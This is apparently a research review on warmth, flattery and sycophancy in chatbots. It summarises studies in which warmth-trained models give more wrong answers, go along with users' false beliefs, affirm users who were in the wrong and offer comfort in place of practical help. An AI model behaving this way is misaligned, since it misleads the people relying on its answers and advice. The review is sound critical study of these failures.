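In that version, the 30% figure is the difference in reliance between groups of users, sorted by how much more or less competent they found the greeting agent than the other one. Every group had received greetings, so the figure does not measure the effect of the greetings. People rated competence after the game, and someone who had often relied on an agent might rate it more highly to be consistent.

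The results from the groups do support the idea that competence matters more than warmth. When the researchers analysed perceived warmth, competence and human-likeness together, competence was the dominant predictor of reliance. Similarly, Hrkalovic, Dudzik and Hao (2026) found that people using AI support to choose whom to work with relied more on AI they saw as intellectually capable, while seeing it as socially capable did not predict greater reliance. These are associations, but they fit the stereotype content model.

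Stated confidence had a far larger effect than politeness in the trivia game. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, people relied on statements of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's", 95% of the time, on moderately confident statements about half the time, and on statements of doubt, such as "It could be", about 10% of the time. Two-thirds of the replies in the greeting experiment were moderately confident, so a friendly greeting had plenty of room to sway people, but greetings changed their choices very little.

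## Whether warmth training makes models less accurate

In the quiz experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one. But training a model to be friendlier may also change its answers. Users could then receive more wrong answers and be more willing to accept them.

### Why tone might affect content

Ibrahim and colleagues expected warmth training to reduce accuracy because friendly wording in human writing often goes with white lies and softened truths. The prediction about models is their own inference from research on politeness between people.

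Human feedback could have a similar effect if people prefer replies that agree with them, even when the replies are wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this preference in three collections of human choices between chatbot replies. They used a language model to grade how strongly each reply validated the user. In the collection with the largest gap, people preferred the more validating reply in 35.5% of cases and the less validating one in 24.9%. In the collection with the smallest gap, the shares were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it, such as correct facts. Human choices seem to reward unwarranted agreement only weakly, at least in these collections.

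The grading instructions that developers write for training may matter more. A language model can use these instructions, called a rubric, to grade another model's replies during training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for supportiveness, the rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views", although the request had not mentioned agreement. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, and other copies on rubrics for the opposite values. The copies trained on the original values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. With a neutral grader, the figure was 37.9%. The researchers picked values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, so the experiment shows that this can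 happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

### Five models before and after warmth training

Ibrahim and colleagues tested their prediction on Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. They told GPT-4o to write the warm training examples "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend" and to avoid emoji. After training, they gave the original and warm versions of each model the same questions from four standard test sets.

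| Test set | Subject | Questions | Rise in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 points |
| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories and other false claims | 125 | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 points |

The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Two of the researchers also marked a sample, and they agreed with GPT-4o on 90% and 86% of the answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the model and the test. After adjusting for those differences, the researchers estimated that warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average.

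Some of the new errors supported a myth. A warm model asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". Other errors had nothing to do with pleasing the user. The warm GPT-4o, asked which war without American participation had the most casualties, named the Second World War and added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

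The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. In these, the user expressed sadness, anger or happiness, expressed closeness to the model or admiration for it, or said how much was at stake. In another set of questions, the user also stated a false belief, for example by saying they had told friends that the answer was London when it was Paris.

| What the user added | Warm models' extra errors |
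|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Anger, happiness and closeness made no reliable difference to the gap. In the same analysis, the gap was 11 points when the user expressed a false belief and 6.8 points when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion. The warm models would therefore have made most of the extra errors without the false belief, and only about 4 of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to go along with the user.

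The effect of sadness also varied by model. In their preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues report that, on questions without a false belief, sadness widened the accuracy gap between the warm and original versions from 9.7 to 20.8 points in Qwen-32B, from 0.3 to 13.0 in Llama-8B and from 4.8 to 11.5 in Llama-70B. But the gap narrowed from 15.1 to 9.2 points in Mistral-Small and from 4.1 to 2.3 in GPT-4o. Some warm models may thus be especially unreliable with sad users.

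### The headline range of 10 to 30 points

According to the paper's summary, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher, but the average increase was 7.43 points. The range seems to describe the larger increases, which occurred in certain models with certain kinds of message.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested each of the five models with 18 kinds of message, for a total of 90 combinations. Averaged over the four test sets, the gaps ranged from 0.25 points, for Llama-8B with a plain question, to 27.5 points, for Qwen-32B with a sad user who stated a false belief. Only about a third of the combinations had gaps of at least 10 points, and nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. GPT-4o's gap reached 8.1 points when a user who expressed closeness also stated a false belief.

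The average therefore better reflects what happens with an ordinary question. GPT-4o's error rate on plain questions rose by only four percentage points, from 8.2% to 12.2%, but that is a relative increase of about half.

### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style of the examples. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge and a test of mathematical reasoning. The warm versions did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The other four models are therefore unlikely to have lost general knowledge or reasoning ability. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a general loss of safety training does not explain the errors either.

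After warmth training, some models refused ordinary questions at a different rate. Ibrahim and colleagues counted 633 refusals on medical questions by the original Llama-70B and 50 by the warm version. They left these refusals out of the error rates, so some of the warm model's extra errors may come from hard questions that the original declined to answer.

The warm models' replies were 143 characters shorter on average, but this explains little of their higher error rate. Each additional 100 characters was associated with a 0.32-point lower error rate, and adjusting for length reduced the estimated effect of warmth training only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

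As the most important control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions tested. If the conversations or retraining itself had made the warm models less accurate, the cold models should have lost accuracy too. The comparison is less clean for GPT-4o because the researchers trained its cold version more gently than its warm one to keep the training stable.

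Finally, the researchers gave the three models written instructions to be warm. Accuracy sometimes fell, by as much as 14 points in Qwen-32B when users stated false beliefs, so the problem does not depend entirely on retraining. But the effect was smaller and less consistent than with retraining. In the preprint's figures, the instructions raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions by 4.4 points, so warmth does not always make a model less accurate.

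### The case for a neutral baseline

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the drop in accuracy after warmth training comes mainly from a mismatch between the training conversations, which are long and varied, and the tests, which are short factual or reasoning questions. A model that adapts to one kind of text may get worse at the other, whatever the tone. They say researchers need a neutral baseline to measure this effect, such as a model retrained on the same conversations with the original replies unchanged.

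They assembled 15,870 conversations from the source Ibrahim's team had used and made three versions. One kept the original replies, one made every reply warm, and one matched the tone to the task, with direct answers to factual questions and warm ones to people seeking support. They trained three models on each version. Each model had about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The table shows the average change in the three models' scores after this training, calculated from the published results.

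| Test | Neutral replies | Warm replies | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 points | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 points | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| MedQA | −5.0 points | −5.3 | −4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −13.3 points | −8.0 | −6.0 |

On the three tests that Ibrahim's team also used, neutral retraining lowered accuracy about as much as warm retraining did. Someone who saw only the results for warm retraining could easily blame warmth for a loss that neutral retraining also caused.

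The cold control, which Shi and colleagues do not mention, answers part of their objection. Qwen-32B and Llama-70B lost little or no accuracy when retrained in the same way on the same conversations in a cold style. Mismatch alone therefore cannot explain why the warm versions of these two models did worse.

But a cold style isn't neutral. Short, direct replies may suit factual tests, and that advantage could have hidden some damage from training on the conversations. The gap between warm and cold models would then combine the harm from warmth with the benefit of directness. Ibrahim's team also didn't train cold versions of Llama-8B and Mistral-Small, and Mistral-Small had the largest loss in accuracy on plain questions. A neutral baseline would have helped with both problems.

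The two studies also differ in ways that make the newer one a poor test of the older one. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. Retraining a model this heavily may reduce its accuracy more, whatever the style. Their neutral replies also came from an early version of ChatGPT, and learning to imitate an older model could itself reduce accuracy.

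Their tests also gave tone less chance to affect the answers. Ibrahim's team had asked for free-text answers, in which a model can hedge or humour the user, whereas these tests used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA. The sycophancy test among them could hardly have detected any harm, because the original models already sided with the user's stated opinion in 94% to 96% of cases.

Even so, the critique weakens the claim that the full 7.43 points come from warmth. The cold control gives good reason to think that warm training itself lowers accuracy in larger models, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Training the same models on warm, neutral and cold versions of the same conversations and asking for free-text answers would give a much better estimate.

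### Matching the tone to the task

Shi and colleagues ran another experiment with 4,803 training examples chosen to resemble the tests. In one version every reply was warm. In the other, the tone was direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm when the user was mistaken, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

Most of the factual losses disappeared. Averaged across the three models and TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, scores fell by about half a point with warm replies throughout and by about two points with matched tones. This supports the view that unsuitable training data caused much of the earlier loss. However, the examples came from the training portions of many of the same tests, which may have raised the scores. The experiment also had no neutral version, a baseline that the researchers want other studies to include.

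Training models to be warm throughout did make them less honest on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, for example when someone asks for an article proving that the moon landings were a hoax. Honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. With matched tones, one model gained 20 points and the others lost 8 and 6. Both versions were trained on the same questions, so this comparison suggests that indiscriminate warmth can make a model less honest even when its factual knowledge does not decline.

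The researchers also placed emotional sentences before or after test questions, as Ibrahim's team had done. On the same three factual tests, accuracy fell only about one point more, on average, for the two warm models tested than for the originals. The earlier finding about sadness may therefore depend on the model or on how it became warm.

Written instructions also gave mixed results. With Ibrahim's team's warm prompt, GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, although part of the drop may come from marking that required an exact match and penalised rephrasing. When instructed to be warm about feelings but direct about facts, the model scored 74.6%. The first prompt raised Llama-8B's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved its score on a test of medical reasoning. The researchers suspect that the detailed prompt happened to help the weaker model organise its calculations.

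### Agreeable characters and empty reassurance

Developers and users also give models a persona, a described character to play. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 13 small open models 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. They measured each persona's agreeableness by having every model fill in a personality questionnaire while playing it. They then presented 4,950 opinions followed by questions such as "Don't you agree?" and counted how often the models agreed.

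In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often. The correlation was strongest in Llama-8B, at 0.87. It was negative in the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, at −0.48.

The link partly results from how agreeableness was measured, since the questionnaire counts avoiding conflict as part of it. A model told to play someone who dislikes conflict is following its instructions when it agrees. The prompts also asked for opinions, so agreement was not necessarily an error.

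Most personas made the models less sycophantic than they were with no persona. Llama-8B agreed with 36% of the opinions as a generic assistant, but with only about 5% on average when it played a character. Shah and colleagues show that a kindly character tends to agree more than a harsh one, but not that making an ordinary assistant kinder makes it agree more.

A warm reply can also fail by leaving out help the user needs, even if it states nothing false and doesn't simply agree with them. Suppose someone has lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A reply that tells them to take their time and lean on friends may not mention the unemployment claim they need to file. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) measured this by asking raters to ignore the purely supportive sentences and judge whether a useful answer remained. They used questions that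 combined distress with a practical obstacle, and compared versions of one model, OLMo-2, from successive stages of training. After fine-tuning on examples, 52.3% of replies gave comfort in place of the needed help, but only 13.8% did after further training on preferences between replies. Later training can evidently remove much of this problem. As Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge, a commercial model trained in several stages may therefore behave better than the fine-tuned models in these experiments.

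### How the risks could multiply

The harm to users depends on how often the model is wrong and how often they accept its wrong answers. If warmth raises both, the effects multiply. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions wrongly. Adding the average increase from Ibrahim's study would raise the error rate to 27.4%. The acceptance rates of 35% and 53% come from the quiz by Yazan and colleagues, which used a different model with prepared answers.

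| Case | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added warmth | 20% | 35% | 7.0% |
| More errors only | 27.4% | 35% | 9.6% |
| More acceptance only | 20% | 53% | 10.6% |
| More errors and more acceptance | 27.4% | 53% | 14.5% |

The number of accepted errors roughly doubles, although neither increase alone would double it. The quiz used the same answers in both tones, so the calculation does not count the extra errors twice.

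The result is only an illustration, because no experiment has measured both steps with the same model and users. Uncertainty in the quiz result alone means the last figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 19%. If neutral retraining would have caused as many errors, warmth would explain only the extra acceptance.

The calculation also assumes that people accept the new errors as readily as those in the quiz. Some errors may be easier to notice, such as the claim that the United States didn't fight in the Second World War. But when a warm model repeats a user's own false belief, the user already accepts the answer, so the 53% figure is probably too low.

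## Why flattery from a chatbot is accepted or discounted

People call it flattery when a chatbot repeats a user's mistaken belief back to them, which may please them. They use the same word for compliments and for a gushing manner, though the three can have different effects.

### Praise, agreement and a friendly tone

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that accepts this answer is agreeing with an error. A model that calls the user fantastic is praising them, whether or not it corrects the error. A model can also be friendly without doing either.

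| Reply | Praises the user | Agrees with the user | Friendly tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have a gift for numbers. The answer is 6." | Yes | No | Slightly |
| "Correct, 5." | No | Yes | No |
| "Hi there! It's 6. Happy to go through it with you." | No | No | Yes |

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) distinguish praise from validation in *Sycophantic Praise*. Validation, such as "I understand why you feel that way", accepts a feeling without judging the person, while praise, such as "That is a brilliant insight", rates what the person said. They also report that praise and agreement are separable inside language models, so training a model to contradict users more often might not reduce its compliments.

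Whether praise is deserved depends on who receives it. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who solves a simple sum, but an engineer might find it patronising. Vennemeyer and colleagues express this in three steps:

Δ = V − E

W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁Δ)

X = max(0, P − W)

V is the quality of what the user said, and E is the quality expected from that user, both from 0 to 1. W is the praise the user deserves. The logistic function σ makes W rise when people do better than expected, but only up to a limit. P is the praise in the reply, and X is the excess praise. The researchers set the constants α, β₀ and β₁ using their own judgements of chatbot replies. They calculate the excess separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, then combine the three.

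By this measure, 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% of those from DeepSeek V4 Flash contained excessive praise. The rate depended heavily on the subject. Claude's rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral ones. The models overrated what users had said more often than they called users brilliant, which they rarely did. For example, Claude found "a poetic, contemplative quality" in the statement "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance". The researchers had included this statement because it sounds deep but means almost nothing. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised the rate for another model, Qwen3 30B, from 20.4% to 37.7%.

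Any such rate depends on how much praise people consider excessive. Two experienced American schoolteachers, given only the researchers' definition of praise, agreed moderately well with each other about which replies were excessive (0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less with the researchers (0.45).

### Praise with a motive

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* lists five dictionary definitions of sycophancy or a sycophant, and all of them mention self-interest. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on ingratiation, the attempt to make oneself liked by people with power or influence. This research also emphasises motive. People readily accept praise that supports a good opinion of themselves, and they often like the person who gives it. The praise can be true, as when an employee flatters a manager by admiring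 the good half of a plan and keeping quiet about the rest.

Praise loses much of its effect when the recipient can see the motive behind it. Du and colleagues write that empathy strengthens trust because it signals real concern, while flattery often weakens trust because it seems exaggerated or insincere. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite motivation research in which praise stopped working when people saw it as manipulative. For example, a manager might enjoy an employee's compliment on an ordinary day but discount the same compliment the day before a pay review.

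Du and colleagues point out that a language model has no self-interest in the usual sense, and that its flattery lacks other features of human flattery. Skilled human flatterers steer a conversation towards subjects that invite praise, while chatbots mostly wait for the user to express a view. Human flattery often has witnesses, who may ridicule it, but a conversation with a chatbot is usually private. Flattery from a chatbot might therefore arouse less suspicion than flattery from a person. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite two studies to support the claim that users generally do not see praise from AI as strategic. Users could still suspect the company behind the chatbot, which has a reason to keep its customers happy.

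People can judge the intentions behind a machine's compliments even when they know it is a machine. *How to Compliment a Human* (2023) describes a test of a mirror that gave people four types of compliment. The type of compliment affected how well-intentioned and trustworthy it seemed, although people said that using the mirror felt like interacting with a computer. The researchers recommended earnest, personal compliments.

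### Praise from a computer in 1997

The classic experiment on machine flattery, Fogg and Nass's *Silicon sycophants* (1997), came from the group that proposed the social actors thesis. In it, 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task. Some received praise presented as sincere, some received praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and the rest received plain feedback.

Compared with people who received plain feedback, those who received praise they knew was meaningless were in a better mood, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Their responses were similar to those of people who received sincere praise.

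Fogg and Nass's experiment had only about 14 people per group, too few to show that sincere and empty praise work equally well. It also had no group that received flattery from a person, so they compared their results with earlier research on people to conclude that computer flattery works like human flattery.

The experiment measured only feelings and ratings. It therefore suggests that people enjoy praise from a computer, but it doesn't show whether praise makes them believe what the computer says about anything else.

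The result may also depend on how used people are to computers. Heyselaar could not reproduce the same group's politeness effect and suggested that it had depended on novelty. Praise from a computer was unusual in 1997, while a regular chatbot user may now see it every day. However, Vennemeyer and colleagues cite both the 1997 experiment and a 2026 study by Chai, Li and Huang as evidence that praise from machines affects people even when they recognise it as insincere.

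### Two opposite predictions

Chatbots often combine praise with agreement. Theories give reasons to expect that a warm delivery could make the agreement either more or less persuasive.

Warmth could make a chatbot's flattery easier to accept because people tend to trust a partner they like, and a compliment makes agreement feel like support. Compliments also increase social presence, which may lead users to rely on the relationship rather than examine the argument.

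Warmth could also reveal the motive behind flattery. Sun and Wang describe research suggesting that people often take a single friendly signal at face value. Past a certain threshold, several signals together can look like a tactic, and people then draw on what they know about persuasion. A user might accept "Your concern is reasonable" but become suspicious of "You're absolutely right, and what a thoughtful perspective!"

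Because the theories conflict, Sun and Wang treated the combined effect as an open question.

### A chatbot that agreed about driverless cars

Sun and Wang separately varied the chatbot's tone and its stance on driverless cars. Their 224 participants rated how artificial and insincere it seemed, and whether it was pretending in order to please them. The researchers reversed these ratings to get an authenticity score out of 7.

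| Tone | Balanced view | Moved towards the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Agreement made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and the complimentary one less so. The difference between these two effects was significant (p = .033), which supports the prediction that warmth makes the motive behind the agreement more apparent. But judging by the published standard errors, neither effect would be significant on its own. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that tone changes the effect of agreement than that agreement makes a neutral chatbot seem more authentic or a complimentary one less authentic.

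Sun and Wang used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of agreement on trust in the chatbot's reliability and expertise passed through authenticity. This indirect effect was 0.16 points lower when the chatbot gave compliments.

But agreement also made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, which raised the same kind of trust by 0.25 points in the researchers' analysis. Compliments increased social presence, which raised that trust by another 0.16 points. A chatbot that both agreed with people and complimented them may therefore have lost trust in one way while gaining it in others. Participants rated authenticity, irritation and trust in the same questionnaire, so the researchers had to assume which affects which.

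Of the roughly 56 participants whose chatbot both agreed with them and complimented them, 26 expressed scepticism in their comments, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. A man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone thought it did so because he was making good points, not because of its programming. Its instructions were to side with the user and supply supporting arguments.

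The difference in tone may have been too small for a good test. Participants rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for how complimentary it was and the neutral one 4.81, a gap of 0.16 points, compared with 0.70 in a pretest. With the published standard errors, a gap this small would normally be far from significant, but the paper reports p = .012, so one of the figures may be wrong. The instructions for giving compliments also included the phrase "You're absolutely right!", so even the balanced chatbot could sound as if it agreed.

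Opinions of driverless cars did not change significantly overall. Among people who already leaned one way, 72.9% held their view at least as strongly after the chatbot agreed with them in a neutral tone, compared with 67.9% when it agreed and complimented them. After a balanced conversation, the figures were 57.1% with a neutral tone and 60.4% with compliments. The groups were too small to show whether compliments weakened the effect of agreement.

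### Being told that one was right

A chatbot's agreement has more serious consequences when the subject is how someone treated another person. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this with 2,405 people.

The team first checked how often 11 language models endorse what users have done. On requests for advice, the models did so at a rate 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. This counts only replies that clearly took a side, which fewer than half of each model's replies did. On posts where Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

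In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit. In one, a man told his family about his wife's pregnancy at Christmas at his brother's home, three weeks after his brother's wife had miscarried. Reddit users had judged him in the wrong, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Participants read an affirming or critical reply, written in either a neutral, machine-like tone or a warm, human-like one. The warm critical reply opened with "Hey there", included a promise to be honest like a friend, and ended with encouragement and a heart emoji.

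Participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. In the published results, affirmation raised people's sense of being in the right by 2.07 points on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34. Tone had no significant effect on either outcome and did not significantly change the effect of affirmation.

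An earlier version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), covers only two of the three experiments but gives fuller figures for tone. The table shows how ratings of three replies differed from ratings of the neutral critical reply. The last column is the sum of the separate effects.

| Rating | Neutral, affirming | Warm, critical | Warm, affirming |
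|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +0.15 | +2.15 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | +0.12 | −1.43 |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +0.83 | +0.23 | +0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Trust in its capability | +0.47 | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.41 | +0.39 |

Warmth added almost nothing to the effect of affirmation on people's judgement of themselves. A small effect is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect of warmth in critical replies runs from −0.16 to +0.47 points. Even the upper limit is less than a quarter of the effect of affirmation.

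Affirmation raised trust in the AI's integrity by 0.61 points when the tone was neutral, but when the tone was warm, trust was about the same for affirming and critical replies. This was the only outcome that tone significantly affected after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The result fits Sun and Wang's finding that agreement raises trust less when the chatbot is also friendly.

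Suspicion is one explanation. Another is that the trust questionnaire included questions about whether the AI was considerate and had goodwill. A friendly manner may already have created that impression, so affirmation could add less to it.

Flattery apparently persuades people about as much when they trust its source less. People who read the warm affirming reply trusted the AI no more than those who read warm criticism, but they still felt about two points more in the right. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people the neutral-toned replies and said that either a person or an AI had written them. The human label raised trust in the writer's integrity by 1.09 points, but affirmation swayed people about as much under either label.

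In the third experiment, 800 people each had an eight-exchange conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. Both versions of the chatbot had instructions to be polite, respectful and empathic, so they were meant to differ only in stance. Affirmation made people feel 1.03 points more in the right, 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, and 0.61 points more willing to use the chatbot again. These effects were smaller than those for imagined conflicts, perhaps because people already had a settled view of their own quarrels.

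The researchers compared affirmation with criticism and left out a neutral condition because readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. In the third experiment, the critical chatbot had to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been.

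It is also hard to say how often affirmation led people to the wrong conclusion. The researchers relied on Reddit users' verdicts to decide who was wrong in the imagined conflicts. They heard only one side of the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

Experience with AI did not clearly protect people from these effects, which remained after the researchers adjusted for how familiar participants were with AI and how often they used it. In the first experiment, participants with a more positive attitude to AI were more easily persuaded that they were in the right, but the third experiment did not confirm this.

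### When stance matters more than tone

Telling people "You're not in the wrong" convinced them about as well in a machine-like tone as it did with a friendly greeting. If people are persuaded mainly by the stance a chatbot takes, removing compliments and emoji from its replies would not make its agreement much less persuasive.

A neutral tone could even make users more likely to accept unwarranted agreement, because it makes the agreement look like an impartial judgement. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Participants often described affirming models as "objective" or "fair", although the models only repeated the user's side. Excessive praise may at least alert some users to the flattery, as it did in the experiment on driverless cars.

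Criticism still had an effect when it was delivered warmly. People who read the warm critical reply were about as willing to make amends as those who read the neutral critical reply. A developer can therefore make a chatbot warm and still have it challenge users, as long as the friendlier tone doesn't change its stance. This is easy to guarantee when replies are written in advance, but training a model to be warm can also make it more agreeable.

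A warm tone may do more to make people accept factual claims than judgements about themselves. In the quiz by Yazan and colleagues, people seemed more likely to accept wrong answers from a warm chatbot, although that evidence was uncertain. Most people have no personal stake in a quiz question such as which animal first recognised itself in a mirror. But someone who hopes to hear that a quarrel was not their fault already has a strong reason to accept that answer, so a warm greeting may add little.

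The effect of praise is the least certain, because the warm replies about family conflicts differed in their whole style, and the compliments in replies about driverless cars overlapped with agreement. An experiment that included or left out praise, agreement and friendliness separately would need eight versions of each reply. It could show whether "That's a thoughtful question" persuades people in a way that "Hi there!" does not.

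## How a text exchange comes to feel close

Someone can enjoy a chatbot's compliments without feeling close to it. Psychologists often explain closeness by what happens when one person tells another something personal. Walther proposed the hyperpersonal model to explain why such exchanges can feel closer in text than in person. Both accounts are about people, so applying them to chatbots is an inference, although researchers have begun to test parts of the first on chatbots.

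### Disclosure and response

In 1988 Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver described intimacy as a process between two people. One person discloses something, the other responds, and the first interprets the response. Intimacy grows if the first person feels understood, validated and cared for, a feeling psychologists call perceived responsiveness.

Suppose someone admits to a friend that they failed their driving test for the third time and told their family they had passed. The friend could show that they understand the problem by replying, "So now you have to keep the story up as well." They could validate the person with "Plenty of people would have said the same," or show care with "Don't be too hard on yourself tonight." Asking "Which manoeuvre did you fail on?" might be useful, but it probably wouldn't make the person feel closer to the friend.

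Laurenceau, Barrett and colleagues later found support for this account in face-to-face relationships, where perceived responsiveness helped explain the link between disclosure and intimacy.

In this account, closeness depends on what the person who disclosed something perceives, so a chatbot would not need to understand or care about anyone for a user to feel close to it. A friendly greeting would probably matter less than the reply to something personal. A user who only asks for recipes gives the chatbot little personal to respond to.

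### The hyperpersonal model applied to chatbots

Walther proposed the hyperpersonal model in 1996. Its four parts concern the sender, the receiver, the channel and the feedback between the two people.

People typing messages can choose what to show, and their readers do not see a bored look or a habit of interrupting. In an experiment that Walther describes, one member of each pair tried to make the other like or dislike them during an online chat about hamburgers. How much the partner liked them depended on how much they agreed with the partner, including about the partner's favourite hamburger. Walther concludes that people make themselves likeable more by how they respond to other people's opinions than by declaring affection.

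A chatbot also shows a favourable side, but its developers mostly chose that side in advance through training, whereas a human sender chooses it for a particular reader. If the hamburger result applies to chatbots, a model that readily agrees could become likeable without using any friendly phrases. The user is also a sender and can leave out unflattering details. The chatbot responds only to what the user includes, so it is more likely to approve.

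Receivers fill in what they cannot see, and if the first clues are favourable, they tend to idealise the sender. Walther originally linked this to group membership, because receivers overestimate how similar they are to a sender who seems to belong to their own group. He later added other starting points, such as a sender's vague resemblance to someone the receiver knows.

A chatbot's greeting can make a favourable first impression and leave users much to imagine, but those who know they are talking to a program may not imagine the rest. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) reports that users of companion chatbots valued their constant availability and endless tolerance, while denying that they had "real" human qualities such as sentience. Constant availability is a real advantage of a program, so a user might prefer a chatbot to a friend in some respects without idealising the chatbot.

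Writing gives people time to edit. In one of Walther's experiments, students wrote to someone they believed was a professor, a high school student or another college student. They edited more when the supposed partner was more desirable, and raters judged the more heavily edited messages to be more affectionate. A language model can produce polished, affectionate text without the extra time. Users can still edit their own messages, but they may have less reason to try to impress a program.

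Walther also expected slower media, such as e-mail, to encourage sociable talk by removing time pressure. Later studies found people were sociable in live text too, even during sword fights in an online game. A chatbot's quick replies therefore need not prevent closeness.

Feedback is supposed to strengthen the other three effects. People treat a partner according to their idealised picture, and the partner starts to live up to it. The idea comes from a 1977 experiment by Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid, in which each man saw a photograph, supposedly of the woman he was about to speak to by telephone. Men who expected an attractive partner behaved differently, and so did the women they spoke to. Independent listeners could hear the difference in recordings.

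Something similar could happen with a chatbot, because a language model's reply depends on the conversation so far. A user who writes to it as a trusted friend may get friendlier replies and then confide more. Kirk and colleagues found that models with a prompted style changed considerably when simulated users asked them to, but this doesn't show that they would drift gradually without being asked. It is also uncertain whether a friendlier chatbot leads users to write more warmly. In the embassy task by Derner and colleagues, people did not write noticeably more warmly to the friendly chatbot, although people searching for a building have little reason to.

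Feedback may also change how people see themselves. Walther describes an experiment in which people answered questions as if they were extroverted or introverted. Those who received feedback that confirmed the performance later described their own personalities in more extreme terms. A chatbot that often calls a user perceptive might have a similar effect, though this is a further inference. Walther notes that researchers have paid little attention to feedback, or to whether the four parts work together, even in communication between people.

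### The same disclosure in text and in person

Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock tested one way text might increase intimacy. They had 85 American students discuss survival tips for new students with a partner, either face to face or by live chat. The partner worked for the researchers and followed a script. In some conversations, she supported two of the tips with personal stories that mentioned her parents' divorce and her problems with her weight. In the others, she supported the same tips with impersonal arguments.

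According to Walther's summary of a 2011 paper, students who received personal stories from a partner felt more intimacy in chat than in person. Those in chat were also more likely to think the partner had confided in them because of their relationship, rather than because of her personality or the medium. This interpretation statistically accounted for the extra intimacy. Users are less likely to interpret a chatbot's words this way if they assume it says the same things to everyone.

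Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock (2013), in *From Perception to Behavior*, used the same experiment to examine what the students disclosed in return. The last column of the table gives the share of these disclosures that coders placed in the more intimate category.

| Partner's arguments | Medium | Perceived intimacy of partner's disclosures | More intimate disclosures in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | Face to face | 2.74 | 7% |
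| Impersonal | Chat | 2.34 | 3% |
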